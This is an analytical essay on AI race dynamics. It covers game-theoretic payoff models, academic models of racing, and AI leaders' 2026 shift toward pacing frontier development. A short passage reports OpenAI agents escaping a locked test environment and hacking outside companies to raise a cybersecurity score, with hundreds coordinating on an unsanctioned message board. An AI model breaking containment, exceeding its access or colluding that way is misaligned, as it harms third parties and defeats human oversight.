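The belief that rivals will build advanced AI whatever we do combines a prediction that they will build it with a causal claim that our restraint would not change that. If a rival will keep building as long as we do, but would stop if we stopped, the prediction looks correct every year we carry on, even though the causal claim is false.

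Whether arriving second is worse depends partly on how much a lead helps, which isn't obvious. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some business scholars think late entrants often do better. The answer also depends on who should have the technology, which is a question of values. An American official and a Brazilian who trusts neither Washington nor Beijing could agree on every fact and still disagree about how bad it would be for China to win.

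The conclusion also needs an unstated value judgement that avoiding second place is worth the extra danger of hurrying. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be equally bad whoever caused it, and that racing makes one much more likely, can accept all three premises and still refuse to build.

### When belief decides the outcome

Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

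| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If the developer thinks the other developer will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better when p is above 50 percent.

Each developer's belief therefore determines its choice. If both put p at 40 percent, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so both race and get 1 each. If both put it at 60 percent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so both hold back and get 4 each. In both cases the technology and payoffs are the same, and each developer does what the other thought more likely. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone.

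Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner could dominate the world economy. Racing is then worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always more than the 4p from holding back. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Here a developer's belief about its rival doesn't affect its choice, because it would race even if it were certain that the rival would hold back.

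*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. By this measure, more capability always helps, and a country that pauses for safety loses ground if its opponent carries on. The measure leaves out the chance that the country's own AI causes a disaster. A government that took that danger seriously might value racing alone at 3 instead of 5, and its choice would again depend on its beliefs about the other side.

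Restraint is harder to achieve with more developers. Suppose there are five, and restraint works only if all of them hold back. A developer that holds back gets 4 if the other four do too and 0 otherwise, while one that races gets 3 if the other four hold back and 1 otherwise. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all four others will do so is above 50 percent. If each of them independently holds back with probability q, then q⁴ must be above 0.5, which means q must be above about 84 percent. With ten developers, q must be above about 93 percent.

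Those figures depend on the developers deciding independently. If they all followed the same treaty or government order, they would tend to hold back together or race together, and the confidence needed in each would fall back towards 50 percent. An agreement can therefore help by tying their decisions together, even if it doesn't make any single developer more cautious.

### What verification and penalties change

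Promises alone may not create the necessary confidence. Whatever a developer in the first game plans to do, it benefits if its rival holds back. Its payoff rises from 0 to 4 if it also holds back, and from 1 to 3 if it races. Developers that intend to race therefore have a reason to promise restraint, just as sincere ones do. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games of this kind in 1990. This limits how much rivals can infer from AI executives' public offers to slow down together.

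Penalties work by changing the payoffs. If every developer who races in the prisoner's dilemma is fined 2, the payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 3 and the payoff from racing together falls to −1, so holding back is better whatever the other developer does. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the fine must be 4 to have the same average effect.

A weaker system might punish a lone violator but collapse if everyone broke the rules. The payoff for racing alone would again be 3, but the payoff for racing together would still be 1, as in the table. Belief would then decide the outcome, where before it made no difference. Persuading developers that restraint is possible could work in this case, but only because of the penalty.

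Verification makes penalties possible and also reduces how much a developer loses by trusting the wrong rival. A developer that quickly finds out its rival is racing can resume work before falling far behind. If that raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.8, holding back becomes worthwhile once the developer is about 17 percent confident that its rival will do the same, compared with 50 percent before.

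The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a pause along these lines in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A leading company would stop its research into more capable models, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if others did not follow. Irving was replying to the writer Scott Alexander, who wants a global pause but, in *Against SURA* (2026), criticises the view that companies should stop alone even if they expect the race to go on without them. If a global pause fails, Alexander would have the most safety-minded companies stay ahead, then stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts and spend that time on safety research.

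They disagree mainly about whether our restraint will change what rivals do. Alexander's backup plan is for the case where it won't, while a conditional pause is a way of finding out. The test would be awkward, as Irving admits, because the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, and companies seldom do that.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from cheating, and a large loss if everyone cheats. Both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves, since a company that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival a reason to trust it less in return. The researchers caution that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

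Drug companies also gain a lot from being first to market, but they do not usually race to abandon safety testing. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, legal liability and customers, which together make selling unsafe products expensive. They also note that the American nuclear industry's self-regulation has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator backs it with real sanctions.

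### Models of AI races

In some more detailed models, someone is certain to build the technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines only how careful the winner will be. Each of n teams picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

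A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities vary randomly between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the gain and the cost balance at

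s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero. So even where someone is certain to build AI, the danger depends heavily on how much the teams mind coming second.

In the model, if the two hostile teams learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has more reason to take risks. This result may not count against verification, because teams in the model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. They can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take to win.

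Information is more useful when developers can react to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes beyond a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

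Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, which is a mathematical version of conditional inevitability belief. They study a case where the risk is high enough that two rational firms would both gain from stopping together immediately. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection does not always help, because at moderate trust each firm may be tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

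Fudenberg and Koh's next model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to slow down and speed up again. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. A firm is "pacing" when it stays level with safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Two firms that start level with safety research can keep pacing only if the risk from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing for ever stops being an equilibrium when the risk exceeds (1 − g)α.

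Between those limits, either pacing or racing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The range is (1 − g)β wide, so beliefs matter in a wider range of cases when the firms do each other more commercial harm. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain. Safety spending, which people usually count as preparation, can therefore also make restraint more practical.

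In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. By the model's formulas, if two firms start level, each earns about 16 percent more when both pace than when both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down for a while and its rival never does, the leading firm earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. A profit-maximizing firm would avoid even this small loss.

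The threat of a race can also keep firms from starting one. In some of these equilibria, each firm holds back because it expects the other to race if it breaks away. This restraint breaks down if a firm believes its rival will race whatever it does. Secrecy also weakens the threat, because if firms can hide their most capable models for long enough, a firm that breaks away can build a large lead before its rival responds. Pacing then fails at moderate levels of risk.

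These models simplify a good deal. Both 2026 papers assume two firms that differ only in how far ahead they are and care only about profit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two identical players, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. Both it and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assume that safety research advances at a rate no competitor can change. If researchers need the newest AI systems to make progress on safety, slowing development would also slow safety research, and a pause would help less than these models suggest.

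People may also race for reasons that a model of rational firms leaves out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players developed less safely when they fell behind. In each round, a player earns more by developing unsafely: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do worse if the risk is above about 13 percent. If real developers behave like these players, telling a company that it is losing could make it less careful, even if it isn't losing.

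### How talk of a race can help cause one

Researchers worried about this before ChatGPT existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race, as well as the dangers of an actual race. They thought developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. They also looked for ways to describe the technology that would encourage collaboration.

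In the two-developer game, race rhetoric can do damage in two ways. It can make each side think the other is less likely to hold back, though better information might reverse that. It can also make winning look more valuable. If people come to believe that the winner will dominate the world permanently, the perceived payoff for racing alone may rise from 3 to 5, and then reassurance about the rival will not help.

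Some evidence suggests that American fears of China's AI programme are exaggerated. Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan mentions general AI only as something to explore. The government has made no concerted attempt to centralise computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would probably need to do.

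This does not show that China would stay behind if America slowed down. Published plans reveal little about secret ones, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, have said they want to build AGI. But these companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese companies might be able to follow a leader closely but not to lead. If so, a slowdown in America would slow them too, and the race argument would be wrong that restraint changes nothing.

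The article also describes how race talk in one country can weaken supporters of restraint in another. In summer 2025, while experts were meeting in Shanghai, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. For a race to be self-fulfilling, one side's fear must make the other less willing to hold back. The remark describes that step, though it comes from one person and is reported second-hand.

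In June 2026, the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge announced a collection of essays against treating AI as a contest that only one side can win. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors warn that the race framing can become self-fulfilling, and that this matters more than whether it is accurate.

### From expectation to investment

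An expectation can also help make itself true by attracting money. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

By the 1990s, the semiconductor industry was publishing roadmaps that listed what each new generation of chips would need and when. Equipment makers designed their tools to meet those dates, and a chipmaker that fell behind could expect to lose customers to one that kept up. Moore's forecast had become a target, but belief was not enough to meet it. Progress slowed as transistors became extremely small and factories more expensive, and the industry published its last international roadmap of that kind in the mid-2010s.

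Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study how expectations shape technology, described the general pattern in the 1990s. To win support, researchers promise that a technology will achieve something. Once funders and competitors accept the promise and plan around it, the researchers have to deliver what they had only said was possible. Others then join in because they can't risk being left out. Developing the technology goes from optional to required without anyone deciding that it should.

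Something similar has happened with AI, where investors who expect advanced systems pay for the equipment that developers need to build them. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay calling for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. By spring 2026 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

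That spending can keep a race going even after the belief that sustained it is gone. Suppose the two developers in the first game have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and a pause would leave much of the equipment idle. If this lowers the payoff for holding back together from 4 to 3.5, the confidence each developer needs that the other will hold back rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent. If it lowers the payoff to 3, racing is at least as good as holding back, even when the other developer is certain to hold back. The developers are then locked in, much as Hughes's idea of technological momentum would predict.

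Dependence on investment also makes AI development easier to interrupt. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), argues that only two basic forces drive AI progress: Moore's law in the long run and rising investment in the short run. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. A pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and slow progress, and restarting would be difficult.

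wolajacy opposes a pause because they want superintelligence and fear that it may never come. But the argument counts against inevitability. If a pause could end the investment boom, then rapid progress depends on investors' confidence, and governments or companies could interrupt it. What would remain is the slower improvement in chips, which might still lead to advanced AI, but much later.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, wants dangerous AI development stopped, but she thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time because people would not forget about something so valuable (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She and wolajacy could both be partly right. Investors might take ten years to return after a pause, which is long for a company and for safety research but short in the history of a technology.

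A fall in AI share prices in late 2026 provides a small test of whether AI progress depends on confidence. On 30 November, the investor David Cahn wrote in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that the market was crashing because spending on data centres had become unsustainable, but that AI's abilities were improving quickly. If he is right, progress does not follow confidence from month to month. But developers were still using equipment they had bought or ordered when confidence was high, so any effect on progress might take a year or more to appear. Cahn also invests in young technology companies, which gives him a reason to be optimistic.

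### Sustaining a race and starting one

A belief can keep a race going without having started it. AI companies would have had other reasons to compete, including profit, prestige and scientific ambition, even if nobody had mentioned China. American fears of losing to China also had a real cause. Transformer dates them to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

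Whether a change of belief could end a race depends on the payoffs, not on why the race began. In the game where racing alone has a payoff of 3, two developers who began racing for profit would stop if each became confident that the other would too. Where that payoff is 5, they would keep racing even if both were convinced that AI could be stopped, until a large enough penalty changed the payoffs.

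## How AI company leaders went from ruling out a slowdown to asking for one

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI with several co-founders that December. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the emails, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

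### Reasons for building it first

Altman was writing privately, so he probably meant what he said, though he was also pitching an idea to a rich backer. Believing that AI is unstoppable isn't by itself a reason to build it. Altman also had to believe that Google was a poor choice to build it first and that a new lab could overtake Google. He expected to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers by offering startup-like pay inside a nonprofit. He didn't mention that starting another lab could make AI arrive sooner.

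Altman also did not think inevitability made regulation pointless. He told Musk that the lab would "aggressively support all regulation". But a month later, as Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows, he planned to hold back a public letter about regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed.

By September 2017 the founders were arguing about control. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create. They worried that the structure Musk preferred would let Musk himself create one. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions in the negotiation.

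Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement on safety, the company argued that some serious problems might appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers needed access to such models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains that he thought several companies would be able to build powerful AI, and that the danger depended heavily on how they did it. He believed a careful company could lead the others into what he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practices.

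Amodei wrote that account more than five years after the founding, so it may be tidier than his thinking at the time. Besides the belief that others will build AI, it requires that Anthropic's example do more to make its rivals safer than its competition does to make them hurry. Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races, and considers its "top" far too low to justify that.

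### Why Amodei thought a slowdown was untenable

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that authoritarian states would continue if democracies stopped, and that nobody can enforce an agreement on them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him describing the coming years as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He also wrote that the trillions of dollars at stake make it "very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints on it at all".

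He still wanted some restraint. According to Semafor, the essay's policies include controls on chip exports to China and transparency rules for AI companies. Neither policy would require democracies to stop.

In March, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered much the same obstacles in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It suggests that each of Amodei's premises is partly right but too weak to support the conclusion.

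A simple method for building AI makes it hard to stop only if the necessary resources are easy to get. Carlsmith points out that the most advanced AI needs huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. But algorithms keep improving and are much harder to monitor than chips, so any computing power that escapes control becomes more useful over time.

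How long controls could last therefore depends on how much computing power a cheating developer has and how quickly algorithms improve. Suppose the developer has 1 percent of the computing power that today's best models need, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. The developer would catch up with today's models in six to seven years. If the requirement halved every six months, catching up would take a little over three years, so in either case the controls would provide a useful but temporary delay.

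Carlsmith, too, counts unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian states among his main concerns about restraint. But he thinks political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and notes that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before. Amodei's own support for chip controls also weakens this premise, because if democracies can slow China by withholding chips, China's progress depends partly on what democracies do.

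The lack of enforcement was the strongest of the three premises, since no system existed for verifying an international slowdown. Carlsmith treats this as a reason to start "building the brakes", so that governments can slow down if the evidence of danger grows. He expects that to be hard. A system that lets safety research continue and approves each further step is harder to organise than a simple halt, because countries might have to share their algorithms to judge what was safe. International control could also concentrate power dangerously. He is more hopeful about regulation within one country, but still fairly pessimistic.

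He is more critical of people who rule out restraint. He writes that if they admit humanity might need to slow down to survive, their position in that case amounts to "our plan is to die".

### From a warning to a petition

The danger soon became more concrete. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called Mythos proof that AI models were now tools of "global and national strategic consequence".

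In that essay, he also explained why he had asked for so little before. Anthropic had backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, export controls, and better data on jobs. He wrote that these measures were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". This is unusually direct evidence that a company leader asked for less because he thought more wasn't feasible. His other reason was that until recently nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst of them.

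In June he went further and asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by outside experts. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. A government could then block a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. This is a form of licensing, and it wouldn't require anyone to stop training new models.

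Anthropic had made a different request on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, a post about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. By then, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems. In a standard test of speeding up a small training program, Anthropic's models had gone from roughly a 3-fold speedup in May 2025 to a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Anthropic said recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable" but could arrive before most institutions were ready.

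Anthropic therefore thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (development of the most capable models), according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Some coverage overstated this request. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, when it wanted only the option of one.

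On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

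A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) likewise described tools for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

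In his January essay, Amodei dismissed the idea of a slowdown because nobody could enforce one. The July petition gives the same problem as a reason to create a means of enforcement. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

Most employees did not sign. An early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers estimated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. The list reached 1,324 names by 2 August, according to Willison. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, welcomed the admission that society might need more time but thought the text far too weak. He objected particularly to the suggestion that "security measures" could contain machines that improve themselves.

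### Pauses by one company

Meanwhile OpenAI briefly slowed down, which the signatories said competition discouraged. Altman said the July breach had forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

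These pauses show that a leading company can stop alone for a week or two to fix a fault, but they are weak evidence about longer pauses. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company might lose part of its lead by pausing for two weeks and would probably lose all of it by pausing for a year.

Pachocki thought short repairs would not be enough. In September, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

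### What Amodei proposed in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, although progress would still seem fast. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He said this did not mean halting training.

His plan has three steps, each requiring cooperation from more people than the last. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements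 with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", given how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his view. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

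He still thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, and researchers would have had little to study. By 2026 they had plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. The three companies committed themselves to little by agreeing, since none had promised to slow by any particular amount.

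### The White House and the antitrust dispute

The second step needed the government, and the White House was hostile. According to Parekh, Washington called the idea a hoax. President Trump wrote a series of social media posts that week about winning, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Amodei had made this race argument himself in January, but in September he answered it by saying that companies could pace themselves without giving up America's lead.

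Others thought Amodei was still conceding too much to that argument. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserted more than he showed about the dangers of a Chinese lead. Bauschard says Amodei did not explain how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, or why the United States would keep control of an AI powerful enough to provide it.

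On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei later said the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It did not include the limits on speed he had wanted.

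American antitrust law was another obstacle. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to hold back better products could count as one. A company that slows down by itself does not run this risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

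The dispute is relevant to the belief that a slowdown is infeasible, because if companies cannot slow down together partly because the law forbids it, a legislature could remove that obstacle.

### What had changed

Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable in January and necessary in September. His view of a full stop did not change. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

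The reason he stated most clearly was danger, and the dates mostly fit. His June essay followed the discovery of what Mythos could do, and his September essay followed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's June post came out several weeks before the attack, but the evidence that AI was speeding up its own development can explain it.

He also came to think that extra time would be more useful. In the futility calculation, this raises the benefit of a slowdown but not its chance of working. The change was smaller than it looks, because in April 2025 he already wanted to gain time for safety research by holding China back. In 2026 he also wanted companies to slow themselves down.

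There was also some new evidence about whether a slowdown was feasible. The US government had shown that it could act quickly against leading companies when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. The petition showed that senior people at rival companies wanted a way to slow down. Neither was much evidence of whether China would cooperate, and Amodei's plan avoids relying on China's cooperation by leaving global agreement until last.

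Public pressure grew over the same months. In June Amodei credited a "remarkable public backlash" with making policymakers more open to action. On 4 September, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a joint pacing framework. Days before the September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years.

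Anthropic's commercial position had also improved. By September it was ahead of OpenAI, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Because so much had changed within about six months, the causes are hard to separate. Judging by Amodei's essays, danger was most likely the main cause, but he might not have written them if Anthropic had been in third place.

### The charge of self-interest

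Critics have called both positions self-serving. Quartz wrote that the January essay, which warned about the trillions of dollars at stake, also read as a "positioning statement" by the head of a company pursuing them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and the internet, rejects the essay's premise. He writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because technology follows money and regulation changes where the money is.

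Amodei's general reply is that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Altman's 2015 email is also weak evidence against the charge, since he gave the same reason in private that AI executives later gave in public. But he was proposing to start a lab at the time, so the belief already suited his plans.

The call to slow down drew more suspicion. Trent wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay works like a moat, protecting the leading company from competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public days before its June post. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry can restrain itself. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed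 that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also pointed out that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for his evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Amodei had answered some of this in advance. He wrote that for years, whenever Anthropic argued for regulation, people had accused it of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. In June he rejected the view, common in the industry, that AI had a public relations problem. He thought that people were worried because the risks were real, and that it was his duty to be open about them.

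The moat theory doesn't easily explain why Altman and Musk supported him, since a slowdown that protected Anthropic's lead would keep their companies behind. They may have agreed because it required nothing of them. Motives are a poor guide in any case, because a company can benefit from a policy that is also right. A better test is whether the company accepts burdens that its rivals do not.

### The proposal by December 2026

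In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law on the most advanced AI and announced what Anthropic would do without one. Parekh (2026) lists the details in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

| Subject | What Amodei wants in law | What Anthropic was doing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Access like an employee's at every leading company | Had begun working with them |
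| Using a new model to improve the next one | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | A 14-day wait |
| Training | No training beyond set capability levels without matching gains in safety | A delay of at least six weeks before its next large training run |
| Release | Compulsory tests, with power to block a model | No general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better |

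The remaining principle is that companies should assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Amodei described the voluntary measures as experiments and did not promise to keep them permanently.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, in which case waiting 14 days each time would delay the catastrophe by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

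On the same assumption, Amodei's proposed legal wait would gain 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the extra "year or two" he had said could greatly reduce the risk. By this rough measure, Anthropic's own wait provides less than a quarter of even the shorter delay he wants, and the rest depends on a law that binds its competitors. Conditional inevitability no longer stops Amodei from asking for a longer delay, but it still limits what Anthropic will do alone.

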